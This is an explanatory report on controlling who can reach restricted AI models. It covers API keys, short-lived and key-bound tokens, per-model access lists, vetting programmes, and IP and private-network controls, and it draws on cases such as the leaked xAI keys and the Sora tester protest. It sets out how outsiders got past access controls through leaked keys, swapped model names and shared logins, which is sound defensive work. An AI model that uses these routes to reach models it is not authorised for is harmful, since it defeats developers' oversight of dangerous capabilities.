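A long random address can serve as a key. Tennison uses the term capability URL for a web address that gives access to anyone who has it. Password-reset emails and many document-sharing services use such links. They are convenient because the recipient needs no account and can pass the link to a colleague. A program can also log in once, collect a set of secret addresses and use them for the rest of the session without further checks.

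Tennison says that, for safe use, the random part of an unlisted address should have at least 120 bits of entropy and come from a secure random number generator. At a million guesses a second, finding a 120-bit value would take about 2 × 10^22 years on average. Tennison also says that links should expire where possible and that the owner should be able to revoke them. Giving each recipient a different link lets the owner cancel one without cutting off everybody else. Even if a password-reset link expires after 15 minutes, Tennison notes, a determined attacker could intercept it and use it within that time.

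The W3C's first draft of its guidance on secret links, from February 2014, called the risk of exposure "very high" and advised against making such links the default. *Comments on "Good Practices for Capability URLs" FPWD*, a response to the draft, argued that it was a mistake to encourage them at all. The web's designers never meant it to keep addresses secret, and the commenter feared that developers of browsers and logging software would come under pressure to make their products do so.

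Meijer, by contrast, argued that the draft's warning applied even better to passwords and login credentials, and that secret links should be the default. He also doubted that links should always expire. If a link allows only one minor action, leaving it active may be safer than making the user log in again with a more powerful credential. The later version of the guidance is milder than the draft and says that its recommended precautions will often provide adequate security.

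Meijer is right that passwords leak too, and a leaked link to one document does limited damage. For a restricted model, though, the convenience of secret links is a drawback, because the people or organisations the developer has approved can easily pass the link to others. The W3C's draft also warns that misuse is hard to detect, because an intruder's request looks the same as the intended user's, apart from details such as the IP address. An API key is also a random string that works for whoever holds it, but programs usually send it outside the address, in a part of the request that browsers do not display and logs often omit.

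A secret link could still be useful for a narrower purpose, such as inviting an approved tester to set up an account. The link could expire after its first use, and the account would identify the tester on every later request.

### What a hidden address still offers

An unlisted address can be a useful addition to proper access checks. Automated scanners mainly target servers that are easy to find, so an endpoint missing from public indexes should receive fewer of their requests. This makes it easier for the developer's staff to notice someone deliberately guessing names. They can also create a few decoy names that no legitimate user has any reason to call, and treat any request for one as a warning.

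Hiding the address can also delay intruders. Early access loses value over time, so a delay of several weeks would make it less useful to them. A random name might achieve that if nobody leaks it, but an attacker would guess a name like the one in the example above in less than an hour. An address is also hard to hide again after attackers have found it. The operator of NadMesh, the botnet that collected lists of models, had it return every 15 minutes to machines that it had flagged in the previous day.

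The main danger is that a team relies on the hidden address and leaves out other checks. Marr describes servers whose owners clearly thought they were internal, but which were open to the whole internet without a login. Staff also cannot remember random names, so they copy them into documents and chat messages, where more people can see them.

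## Checking who is calling: keys, tokens and certificates

Outsiders may know every address and model name, so a restricted model needs a reliable check on who is calling. Credentials differ mainly in what a thief can do with a copy. Most are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds them. The strongest depend on a private key that the caller never sends, so a copied token can't be used without the key.

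These are the parts of a request that carry each kind, with the secrets cut short:

```
Static API key       Authorization: Bearer sk-ant-api...

Short-lived token    Authorization: Bearer eyJ...

Mutual TLS           Authorization: Bearer eyJ...
                     + a certificate and signature on connecting

DPoP                 Authorization: DPoP eyJ...
                     + DPoP: a signed statement about this request
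```

A program sends a short-lived token the same way it sends a static key. The token is safer only because of how the service issues it and how soon it expires.

### Static API keys

A service issues a static API key once, and the caller sends the same string with every request. The server looks up the account the key belongs to and checks that the key has not expired or been disabled. These checks do not identify the person or machine that sent the request. Unless the service also restricts where requests come from, a thief can use a copy of the key on any computer, with the owner's permissions, while the key still works for the owner.

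Keys are popular because a developer only has to paste one into a program, but this also leaves copies in scripts, settings files and web pages. Anthropic's *Authentication* warns that anyone who uses a web page can read a key in the page's code. It tells developers to keep the key on their own server.

Default settings affect how long a stolen key works and what it can do. A developer creating a Claude API key in Anthropic's web console can choose a lifetime of 3 hours, 1 day, 7 days, 30 days, a custom period or "Never". An organisation can set a maximum lifetime, which removes the "Never" option. The French developer Mistral AI has a similar policy, but it is off by default and covers only new keys, so an old key with no end date keeps working after an administrator turns the policy on, according to the company's *API key expiration policy*. At OpenAI, a key that a user creates has full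 permissions unless the user restricts it, according to *Assign API Key Permissions*.

### The xAI key leaks of 2025

Two leaked keys for models from xAI, the developer of Grok, show how much access one static key can give. On 2 March 2025 GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, detected an xAI key in a public GitHub repository. Someone using an x.ai email address had uploaded it in an `.env` file, where programs often store settings.

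KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that the key gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models. They included an unreleased version of Grok called `grok-2.5V`, as well as a development model and models named `tweet-rejector` and `grok-spacex-2024-11-04`. GitGuardian's Eric Fourrier inferred that xAI had trained some of them on data from SpaceX and Tesla, but GitGuardian stopped investigating before testing this.

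GitGuardian's system had emailed the uploader on 2 March, but the alert was one of hundreds it sent at the time, and so nobody at GitGuardian looked further. About two months later, Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys independently found the key and wrote about it on LinkedIn. On 30 April, 59 days after the first alert, GitGuardian confirmed that the key still worked.

GitGuardian then spent several hours looking for someone at xAI to tell. The company's website had no `security.txt`, a standard file that lists a security contact, and the one on its sister site X had expired in January 2024. GitGuardian emailed xAI's safety address at 11 a.m. on 30 April. Twelve hours later xAI asked it to resubmit the report through a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Within a few more hours the repository had disappeared and the key had stopped working, but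 xAI did not tell GitGuardian. xAI did not respond to KrebsOnSecurity's request for comment.

An alert to one employee achieved nothing in two months, but the key stopped working less than a day after GitGuardian contacted the company. GitGuardian reasonably criticises the use of a bug bounty programme in place of a security team, because sorting and forwarding a report can take days, but this was not the main cause of the delay here.

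The second leak came on 13 July 2025, when Marko Elez, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), uploaded a script containing an xAI key. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported, citing Caturegli, that the key gave access to at least 52 models. The newest was `grok-4-0709`, created four days earlier. Unlike the earlier report, this one did not describe the models as private or unreleased, so the two totals may not count the same thing. The repository was taken down soon after Caturegli emailed Elez, but the key still worked when the article appeared on 14 July, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it.

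The July article describes the earlier leaker as another DOGE employee. The May article calls that person a member of xAI's technical staff, which fits the email address better.

Neither KrebsOnSecurity nor GitGuardian reported that anyone had misused the keys. Carole Winqwist, GitGuardian's marketing chief, said that an attacker could alter such a model or plant code in the supply chain, but the published details show only that the first key could be used to send requests to the models. An outsider could have used that access to run dozens of models meant for internal work. Caturegli evidently had a list of the models that the July key gave access to, so its holder would not have needed to guess their names.

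### What secret scanning catches and misses

Automatic scanning caught both xAI keys. Scanners search code for strings in a known format, and some also look for long strings that seem random. A distinctive prefix makes keys easier to detect. Claude API keys, for example, begin with `sk-ant-api`, so a scanner can recognise one without analysing the surrounding code.

A scanner of public code cannot find keys in private repositories, in chat messages or on a contractor's laptop. In the Mythos case, contractors reportedly got an API key through a flaw in a data collection platform, and a scanner would have found that key only if someone had posted it in public code. Scanners also have trouble detecting passwords that people made up and keys that a programmer has encoded or split in two.

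A scan of public files finds a key only after it has been exposed, and outsiders run similar searches, as the Discord group's bots did on GitHub. Scanning files on the developer's machine or during the upload is safer because the software can still block their publication.

Scanning also does little if the alert goes to the wrong person. GitGuardian handled the xAI key like any other in its first email, and didn't learn that the key opened private models until someone investigated in April. Alerting the service that issued the key would be more useful, because that service can see what the key opens and disable it without waiting for the person who leaked it.

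### Tokens issued after a login

A person can log in and receive a temporary token instead of storing a permanent key. Their program sends the token with each request, and the server checks that it is genuine and has not expired. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) describes a command, `ant auth login`, for developers working interactively.

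A copied token works until it expires. Some services also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens. A thief who also copies the refresh token may be able to keep access for days or weeks.

Such a token is no more trustworthy than the login behind it. A password with a six-digit code is vulnerable to phishing, because a fake site can ask for both and pass them to the real site within seconds. Passkeys and hardware security keys prevent this, partly because the user has no code to read out or type into the wrong page. The user's device creates a separate pair of keys for each website and gives the site only the public one. At each login, the site sends a random value, and the device signs it together with the web address the browser is visiting. A fake site has a different address, so the real site would reject the signature.

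A passkey protects only the login. Malware can still copy the token that the service issues afterwards, and an attacker may avoid the passkey by claiming to have lost their device if the service then accepts a text message instead.

### Tokens issued to a verified machine

A program that runs overnight has nobody to log in for it. Teams have usually given such programs a static key, but Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer an alternative called workload identity federation. Here a workload is a running program, and its cloud provider or another trusted system vouches for it. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes the process:

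1. The cloud provider gives the program a signed identity token, which states who issued it and which program it belongs to.
2. The program sends this token to Anthropic. Anthropic checks the signature against the provider's public keys and compares the details with a rule that the customer has set up.
3. If they match, Anthropic returns a temporary access token for a service account, which is an identity that belongs to a program.
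4. The program sends the access token with its requests and repeats the exchange before it expires.

The rules can be quite specific. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* gives an example in which OpenAI issues tokens only to automated jobs running code from the main branch of one GitHub repository. But OpenAI also lets customers end a value with a wildcard, which can make a rule too broad. If a rule accepted every repository in a company, anyone who could run a job in any of them could obtain a token.

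A thief who copies the access token can use it from elsewhere until it expires. One who copies the identity token can exchange it for an access token if they also know the required account and rule identifiers. OpenAI's access token never outlasts the identity token, according to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*. Anthropic's can last up to twice the identity token's remaining time, so an identity token stolen with ten minutes left could give the thief twenty minutes of access.

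Federation removes the permanent key only if no other permanent secret can do the same job. Anthropic warns that a static cloud credential that can produce identity tokens undermines federation. Also, if a program's settings still contain a Claude API key, Anthropic's software uses it and ignores federation without warning, so a team could believe it had stopped using a key that its programs were still sending.

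Anthropic made federation generally available in June 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept identity tokens from AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, so a program on any of the three can call their models without a stored API key. For iPhone and Mac apps, Anthropic also supports App Attest, Apple's service for showing that a request comes from a genuine, unmodified copy of an app. The resulting token lasts an hour and works only for ordinary model requests.

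### How much a short lifetime helps

Suppose a static key stays valid for 60 days after it leaks, which is close to what happened at xAI. Compare it with a one-hour token that a thief copies at a random moment. The token is equally likely to have any amount of time left between zero and 60 minutes, so the average is 30 minutes:

```
static key        60 × 24 hours         = 1,440 hours
one-hour token    (0 + 60) ÷ 2 minutes  = 0.5 hours
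ratio             1,440 ÷ 0.5           = 2,880
```

At one request every ten seconds, the thief could send 518,400 requests with the key and an average of 180 with the token.

Any delay before the thief uses the token leaves even less time before it expires. If the thief waits 20 minutes, a third of stolen tokens will have expired, and the average time left across all thefts, counting expired tokens as zero, falls to about 13 minutes. After an hour, all of them will have expired. Had the xAI employee uploaded a one-hour token, it would have stopped working within an hour, even if nobody had read GitGuardian's email.

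The lifetimes that customers can choose vary widely. These averages assume that the theft happens at a random point in the credential's life and that nobody cancels it early:

| Credential | Lifetime | Average time left when stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API key, longest preset with an end date | 30 days | 15 days |
| Claude federated token, longest setting | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude API key, shortest preset | 3 hours | 90 minutes |
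| Claude federated token by default; OpenAI federated token at most | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Claude federated token, shortest setting | 1 minute | 30 seconds |

These figures do not apply if the thief can keep obtaining new tokens. Malicious software on a developer's laptop could copy each token as it arrives. A contractor who can log in again every hour has access for as long as the account exists, so one-hour tokens alone would not have ended two weeks of use like that of Mythos Preview. Even half an hour is plenty of time to get a working exploit from a model that is good at writing them.

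### Credentials bound to a private key

Binding a token to a private key can make a copy of the token useless immediately. The caller's machine holds the private key and uses it to sign data. The server checks the signature with the matching public key, so the private key never crosses the network.

Mutual TLS is one way to check who is calling. In ordinary TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, usually only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS the caller presents one too, and proves that it holds the matching private key by signing part of the opening exchange. *RFC 8705*, an internet standards document by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, describes how to tie a token to that certificate. The service that issues the token records a hash of the certificate, a short fingerprint that is practically impossible to forge. When the caller later uses the token, the server hashes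 the certificate on the current connection and must refuse the request with code 401 if the two hashes differ. A thief who found the token in a log would fail this check, and copying the certificate would not help without the private key.

Certificates are awkward in browsers, which tend to interrupt the user with a menu of certificates. *RFC 9449*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes an alternative called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), in which the program signs a new proof for every request and includes it in the request. The proof covers the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The server checks the signature, confirms that the token belongs to the same key, and compares the other details with the request it received. It can also require the proof to include a value the server has just chosen, so that an attacker cannot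 prepare proofs in advance.

A thief who captured both a token and a DPoP proof could reuse them only briefly and only at the same address, and a server can prevent this by recording the identifiers of proofs it has already accepted. But the standard proof does not cover the body of the request. The Claude and OpenAI APIs put the model name in the body, so if either adopted DPoP in its basic form, a thief could replay a captured proof with a different model name. Bedrock's InvokeModel puts the name in the address, which the proof covers. The standard allows services to extend the proof to more of the request, and a service with a restricted model would have good reason to do so.

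Neither method helps much against an attacker who controls the caller's machine. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that malicious code running inside a web application can use the application to sign proofs, and they see no practical defence at that level. If the private key is an ordinary file, the attacker may copy it along with the token. A security chip that never releases the key prevents this copying, so the attacker needs continued access to the machine to use the key.

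OpenAI offers mutual TLS. Once a customer turns it on, requests need an accepted certificate as well as the usual key or token, according to OpenAI's *Mutual TLS*, so an outsider cannot get in with only a stolen token. But OpenAI checks the token and the certificate independently, without the binding that Campbell and colleagues describe, so a token stolen from one of a company's machines should still work on another that has its own accepted certificate. The requirement also does not cover OpenAI's web dashboard, as OpenAI notes on its help page.

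Customers can also use a certificate instead of an API key to obtain OpenAI's short-lived tokens. This feature was in beta in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Configure workload identity federation with X.509 certificates (beta)*. OpenAI does not check the usual lists of cancelled certificates when it exchanges a certificate for a token, so a customer who loses a private key cannot rely on those lists to block its use.

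xAI offers mutual TLS to business customers who request it, according to xAI's *mTLS Authentication*. Anthropic lists API keys, federation and App Attest as the ways to authenticate to the Claude API, but neither mutual TLS nor DPoP. A customer who wants to limit the use of a stolen Claude token therefore has to rely mainly on short lifetimes and restrictions on where requests come from.

### Shared accounts

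Even a strong credential can't identify who used it if several people share it. Suppose ten evaluators share one key, and the log shows that someone used it to call a restricted model at 2 a.m. The caller could be any of the ten, or someone who copied the key from one of them. Network addresses might narrow it down, but not if all ten connect through the same office. Cancelling the key would also cut off evaluators who did nothing wrong, which gives the developer a reason to hesitate.

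Anthropic's older workspace keys, each tied to a division of a customer's account, keep working after the person who created them leaves. Anthropic now recommends personal keys, which stop working when their owner leaves the organisation, and service account keys for shared programs. Both tie each request to a known person or program. With federation, Anthropic also records every token exchange and request against the service account in the customer's audit log.

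A service account can still hide who is using it. If a vendor's evaluation tool sends all its requests from one account, the developer can identify only the tool and has to rely on the vendor to record which evaluator typed each prompt.

### A genuine contractor and the wrong model

Suppose a contractor has permission to evaluate one public model. She signs in with a hardware security key on a laptop whose private key never leaves its chip, and receives a one-hour token bound to that laptop. She then changes the model name in her request to a restricted model's name. Every check in this section still passes, because the account, laptop and token are hers.

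The contractor in the Mythos case reportedly also had permission to use Anthropic models, and stronger authentication could not have established which of those models the contractor was supposed to evaluate.

The technical documents treat identifying a caller separately from deciding what the caller may use. Fett and colleagues state that a valid DPoP proof alone is not enough to decide whether to grant access. OpenAI still checks a federated token's permissions and project access when the program makes a request, and a customer can limit the token further than the service account behind it. By default, Anthropic's federated tokens have the same access as an API key for the workspace. Switching from keys to tokens would therefore still let the contractor use every model she could use before.

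## Checking what the caller may use: access lists for each model

The service can refuse the contractor who changes the model name only if it keeps an access list of which callers may use which models and checks it on every request. The safest rule is default deny, under which the service refuses any request that the list does not expressly allow.

### Default deny for each model

Suppose a developer runs a public model, a restricted preview and an unreleased test model, and three people hold valid keys:

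| Caller | `public-1` | `preview-1` | `test-1` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff tester | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Engineer at a partner company | Allowed | Allowed | No entry |
| Contractor | Allowed | No entry | No entry |

The service could check each request like this:

```
caller = identify(request.credential)
if caller is unknown:
    refuse with 401

model = resolve(request.model)      # replace any alias with the real name
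if (caller, model) is not in access_list:
    log the attempt
    refuse with 404

send the request to model
```

The contractor's key is valid, so she passes the first test. If she asks for `preview-1`, the service finds no entry that pairs her with that model and refuses the request with code 404, however she learned the name.

The alternative is a block list, which lets every recognised caller use every model except those blocked for that caller. If the developer adds a fourth model under default deny, nobody can use it until someone writes an entry, and a legitimate user will complain if the team forgets one. With a block list, all three callers can use the new model as soon as it starts, and the team may not notice that it forgot to block the contractor, because nobody has a reason to complain. The Discord group reportedly reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, so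 even a short delay in blocking callers can matter.

The service may be unable to read the list, for example because a database has failed. Under default deny, it then refuses everyone, including paying customers. A developer can avoid this by keeping a recent copy of the list on each server, but a caller just removed from the list can then keep using the model until the copy expires.

An access list entry may need to cover more than the model's name. Anthropic's verification programme for security professionals now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. The company adjusts the safeguards to each member's tier, so two members who request the same model can be entitled to different behaviour. The service has to look up the tier in its own records, because a caller could claim any tier in the request.

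A mistake about a caller's tier could matter a great deal. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test that used requests for advanced hacking work, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with the access given to members of the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6 Cyber, available only in the higher tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

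### How the check goes wrong

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, includes two relevant flaws in its 2023 list of the ten main risks to APIs. The first on the list, "broken object level authorization", lets a caller change an identifier in a request and get something they have no right to. Swapping one model name for another fits this description. The fifth, "broken function level authorization", lets callers use operations reserved for other users, such as administrators. A test endpoint that answers ordinary customers fits this category better.

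The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue maintained by the non-profit MITRE, classifies software flaws by what the program fails to do. CWE-862, missing authorisation, means that the program never checks whether the caller is allowed to perform the requested action. The narrower CWE-425, direct request or "forced browsing", covers web applications that fail to check permission at every restricted address, often because their designers assumed people would arrive only by following links.

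If the group in April guessed a URL and the service behind it didn't check permission, the flaw was CWE-425. If they changed a model name in the body of a request, CWE-862 fits better. CWE-863 covers services that check permission but wrongly grant or refuse it, for instance because the access list allows too much. Anthropic has not published enough detail to show which applies.

Forced browsing often exploits menus that hide options without blocking them. A developer's web page may show each user only the models on their access list, but a user can still write a request by hand and put any model name in it. Testing the page by clicking won't reveal this problem. Hugging Face made a similar mistake with its app logs, when it hid the button from outsiders but still answered their requests for the logs.

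Another mistake is to check access at the gateway, where requests enter, but not at the router, which chooses the machine that runs the model. If the router accepts every request from the company's internal network, an evaluation tool that connects to it directly skips the check. The gateway and the router may also read different parts of the same request. Suppose a request has `public-1` in its address and `preview-1` in its body. If the gateway checks the address and the router uses the body, the service approves `public-1` but runs `preview-1`. The router can repeat the check, or accept only requests that carry a signed record of what the gateway approved.

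Aliases can cause the same kind of mismatch. If OpenAI moved its alias `gpt-daybreak-red-latest` from GPT-5.6 Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber, which needs a further approval, a service that checked only the alias would give every Daybreak Red member access to GPT-6 Cyber. The pseudocode above avoids this by replacing the alias with the model's real name before checking the list. Programs run by members without the further approval would then stop working, which would annoy those members but is safer than letting them use the model.

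An access list entry such as `preview-*` saves administrators work, but it grants access to every future model whose name starts with `preview-`. The rules of an access programme can have the same effect. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains that each of the three tiers covers several named models and "new models moving forward". Unless Anthropic reviews its members before each launch, an organisation vetted for Mythos 5.1 gets the more capable successor without a new decision. OpenAI's separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber is stricter, but it means more paperwork for defenders who need the model quickly.

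A refusal can confirm that a guessed model name is real, so the pseudocode returns the same 404 for forbidden and nonexistent models. However, a customer waiting for approval then cannot tell whether they have mistyped the name. The developer should therefore log the true reason for each refusal so that support staff can look it up.

A developer can find most of these mistakes by sending a request for every combination of caller and model and comparing the results with the access list. The example needs nine requests, three of which should fail. With 200 organisations, ten models and four routes, the test needs 8,000 requests, which a program can still send after every change. The tests need to include the internal routes, where callers don't see a menu.

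### How access programmes choose members

Even a correct check only enforces the list, so much of the protection depends on how the developer decides who goes on it. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 with eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries.

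Anthropic chose the new members because a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The potential harm indicates how much a member needs the model, but not how well it will guard its access. Each new member also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first, but the announcement did not list them. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new members. Outsiders therefore cannot easily judge the selection. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into Specialized Access, one of the three tiers of its verification programme.

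OpenAI planned a longer access list for GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier model. TestingCatalog reported that the company planned to expand its Trusted Access for Cyber programme from a pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, their planned defensive work and the workspace they expect to use, and it warns that approval is not automatic. Knowing the workspace could let OpenAI limit approval to that workspace, so that a company's other accounts do not inherit it.

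OpenAI seems to check individual members more closely than the employees of member firms. It has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September 2026. Under the rules OpenAI announced in May, organisations had the easier option of attesting that their own sign-on system resisted phishing (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). If a firm's sign-on system also decides which employees get in, a new employee could gain access without OpenAI seeing their name.

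Anthropic describes Glasswing's members as organisations. Its verification programme also accepts individuals, such as independent researchers and bug hunters, but only for the Defense Access tier. Anthropic can also check people individually, as Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* describes identity checks on individual Claude users for certain purposes.

Developers know least about people who use a restricted model through another company's product. OpenAI has allowed this since June, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes similar plans. The developer's access list then includes the security company that makes the product, and that company decides which of its customers' staff can use the model. Botcrawl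 reported that OpenAI may limit access through third-party platforms because it has less information about who is making requests and why.

| Programme | Whom the developer approves | Announced checks on individual people |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Organisations | None described in the launch or expansion announcements |
| Anthropic's verification programme | Organisations, and individuals for Defense Access | Individuals apply for themselves |
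| OpenAI's cyber programmes, individual members | Individuals | Identity verification and hardware security keys |
| OpenAI's cyber programmes, member organisations | Organisations | The organisation could vouch for its own sign-on (May rules) |
| Products built on a restricted model | The company that sells the product | Mostly left to that company |

### The export controls of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to exclude people by nationality, which the company had no reliable way to check. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

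The government was worried about a way round Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon researchers had reported, not about unauthorised users. But complying with the order depended on what Anthropic knew about its users. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone. Removing foreign companies from the Mythos list would not have been enough, since American companies employ foreign nationals too.

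On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a narrower release, permitting Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that there were around 100 of these organisations. Anthropic could enforce this restriction because it already approved Mythos users by organisation. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, when Anthropic was still working with officials to restore access for Glasswing's other members.

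That month, OpenAI similarly agreed to the administration's request to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had approved. The government was now helping to decide who went on both companies' access lists.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig concluded that AI developers and their customers should consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Establishing nationality for a public model with hundreds of millions of users would mean collecting a huge amount of sensitive information. It would be much easier for a restricted model with a few thousand users, but only if the developer already had a record of each person.

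### What happens as the list grows

Adding people to the list increases the chance that one of them will share access. Suppose 5,000 people can use a restricted model, which is what 200 organisations with 25 users each would produce. Suppose also that each person has a 0.1% chance of sharing access at some point during the programme:

```
chance that one person does not share   = 0.999
chance that none of 5,000 shares        = 0.999^5000        ≈ 0.7%
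chance that at least one shares         = 1 − 0.999^5000    ≈ 99.3%
```

If each person had a 0.1% chance of sharing access, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 5% with 50 people and would pass 50% at 693 people. The 0.1% is only an illustration, but even at 0.01%, there would be about a 39% chance that at least one of 5,000 people would share access.

The calculation assumes that people decide independently whether to share access, but colleagues may have the same login or the same grievance. In the extreme case, either everyone at a company shares access or nobody does. If each of the 200 companies has a 0.1% chance of sharing access, the chance of at least one leak falls to about 18%, but each leak involves 25 people. The average number of people who share access stays at five.

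Giving access only to people who need it reduces the chance. If only 500 of the 5,000 need the restricted model for their work, removing everyone else's access lowers the chance from 99.3% to about 39%. It also leaves outsiders fewer accounts to steal.

Limiting each person's use reduces what an outsider can gain from a shared login, though it does not prevent sharing. Suppose a company with 25 users may send 5,000 requests a day. If the limit applies only to the company, one shared login could use all 5,000. If each person has a limit of 200, outsiders with that login get at most 200 a day, and each request they send reduces what its owner can use. Separate logins may also make people less willing to share, since the developer could trace a leak to them.

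### The Sora protest of November 2024

In 2024, invited testers opened a restricted model to the public. OpenAI had given several hundred artists early access to Sora, its video-generation model. On 26 November, a group of them published a page on Hugging Face where anyone could type a prompt and receive a video. The page apparently sent visitors' prompts to OpenAI with credentials from the early-access programme, so visitors needed no account or key of their own. In an open letter, the group accused OpenAI of using artists for unpaid testing and publicity.

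The group said that OpenAI suspended early access for all the artists about three hours later. OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and that testers did not have to give feedback. It released Sora to the public in some countries on 9 December, less than two weeks after the testers had opened access to it.

An access list for each model would not have stopped this, because the credentials belonged to people who were allowed to use Sora. A low usage limit on each tester would have helped, since a page open to the whole internet would soon have used up one person's allowance. The artists also acted as a group over a shared complaint, which the independence assumption does not account for. The three-hour response was fast, but testers who had nothing to do with the protest also lost access.

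### Whether restricting access defeats itself

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that when restrictions stop people from getting a capable model through supervised channels, they turn to informal tools, foreign providers and smuggled hardware, which nobody monitors. As evidence, he cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

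Gomes writes about models whose weights people can download, which he distinguishes from hosted models. Part of his argument still applies, because a defender whom Anthropic turns away may use a less supervised model instead. But he also expects monitored cloud services with subsidised access to keep more activity where someone can audit it. Glasswing roughly fits that description, since members use a hosted model and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. His argument therefore supports admitting legitimate users quickly more than opening the model to everyone.

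A second objection is that a leak is almost certain once thousands of people have access, as David Lindner argued after the April incident. The calculation above supports this. The list may also have to grow a great deal, since Anthropic expected in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools.

The developer of a hosted model keeps control of it even after someone shares a login. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose giving the most capable models only to vetted organisations, with identity checks, logs and the power to revoke access. They claim only that this preserves controls a developer loses by publishing the weights, not that it would end misuse.

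Their paper proposes these measures but does not test how well they work. Use is also harder to trace if people share accounts or the developer keeps few records. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the company keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, but some customers whose existing agreements bar Anthropic from storing any data can keep those agreements for now. An investigator would have less data on how those customers used the models.

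Delay is useful even if some outsiders get in. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of the Mythos class within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. Glasswing's first members had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and each one they fix before such models spread leaves attackers one fewer to use. But the benefit depends on how quickly people install the fixes, and Anthropic described checking, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck.

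The second objection would be decisive if one leak gave outsiders everything, as a leak of the weights would. With a hosted model, the loss is manageable if the leak comes through one person who has their own login and a low limit. A leak through a shared company account with no individual limits comes much closer to the failure critics describe.

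## Restricting where requests can come from

A network control admits requests based on where they come from or which connection they use. It can make a leaked key useless to most people who find it, even when the key's owner has permission to use the model. But it treats everyone on a permitted network alike, so it works poorly as the only check.

### Lists of allowed addresses

The simplest network control is a list of allowed IP addresses. An administrator enters the addresses a customer's programs normally connect from, and the service refuses requests from anywhere else. An outsider can't get in by faking an allowed address, because the service's replies would go to the real holder of that address and the connection would never open.

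OpenAI's customers can set a list of allowed IP addresses for one project or for a whole organisation. A request with a valid key from an unlisted address gets code 401 with the error `ip_not_authorized`, according to OpenAI's *IP allowlist*. In *401 ip_not_authorized on Render*, forum user Nik_24 described a key that worked on their own computer but got this error when the same program ran on a cloud host.

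A thief who sees the `ip_not_authorized` error has probably also learned that the key is genuine and that they need a different network. Each customer has a separate list, so OpenAI presumably has to recognise the key before it knows which list to apply. A firewall in front of the service could silently drop the connection instead, and the thief would see only a timeout. But the firewall acts before the service reads the key, so it would need one list covering every customer.

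Address lists often admit more people than the administrator intended. Most offices use network address translation (NAT), which gives all their devices the same public address. In *IP restrictions*, the software company StackOne tells customers with a NAT gateway to allow the gateway's external address "to permit all internal traffic", which could include visitors on the guest Wi-Fi. Cloud hosts and commercial VPN services may also share outgoing addresses among unrelated customers, so allowing one of those addresses lets in the other customers too.

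In OpenAI's version, a project's own list replaces the organisation's list, so if the organisation allows one address and a project team adds a range of 65,536 for testing, that project accepts requests from all 65,536. The list also doesn't apply to signing in to OpenAI's web platform, where organisation owners edit it, so an intruder who took over an owner's account could sign in from any address and add their own to the list.

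### Private connections and internal names

A private connection carries requests from a customer's cloud network to the model without using the public internet. OpenAI's *Private Link* describes how this works for customers of Microsoft's cloud, Azure:

1. The customer sends OpenAI its Azure subscription numbers, and OpenAI approves them.
2. The customer creates a private endpoint, which is an address inside its own network that leads to OpenAI.
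3. The customer adds an entry to its private DNS so that OpenAI's host name leads to that address.
4. The customer's program sends its usual request, with its usual key, to the host name.

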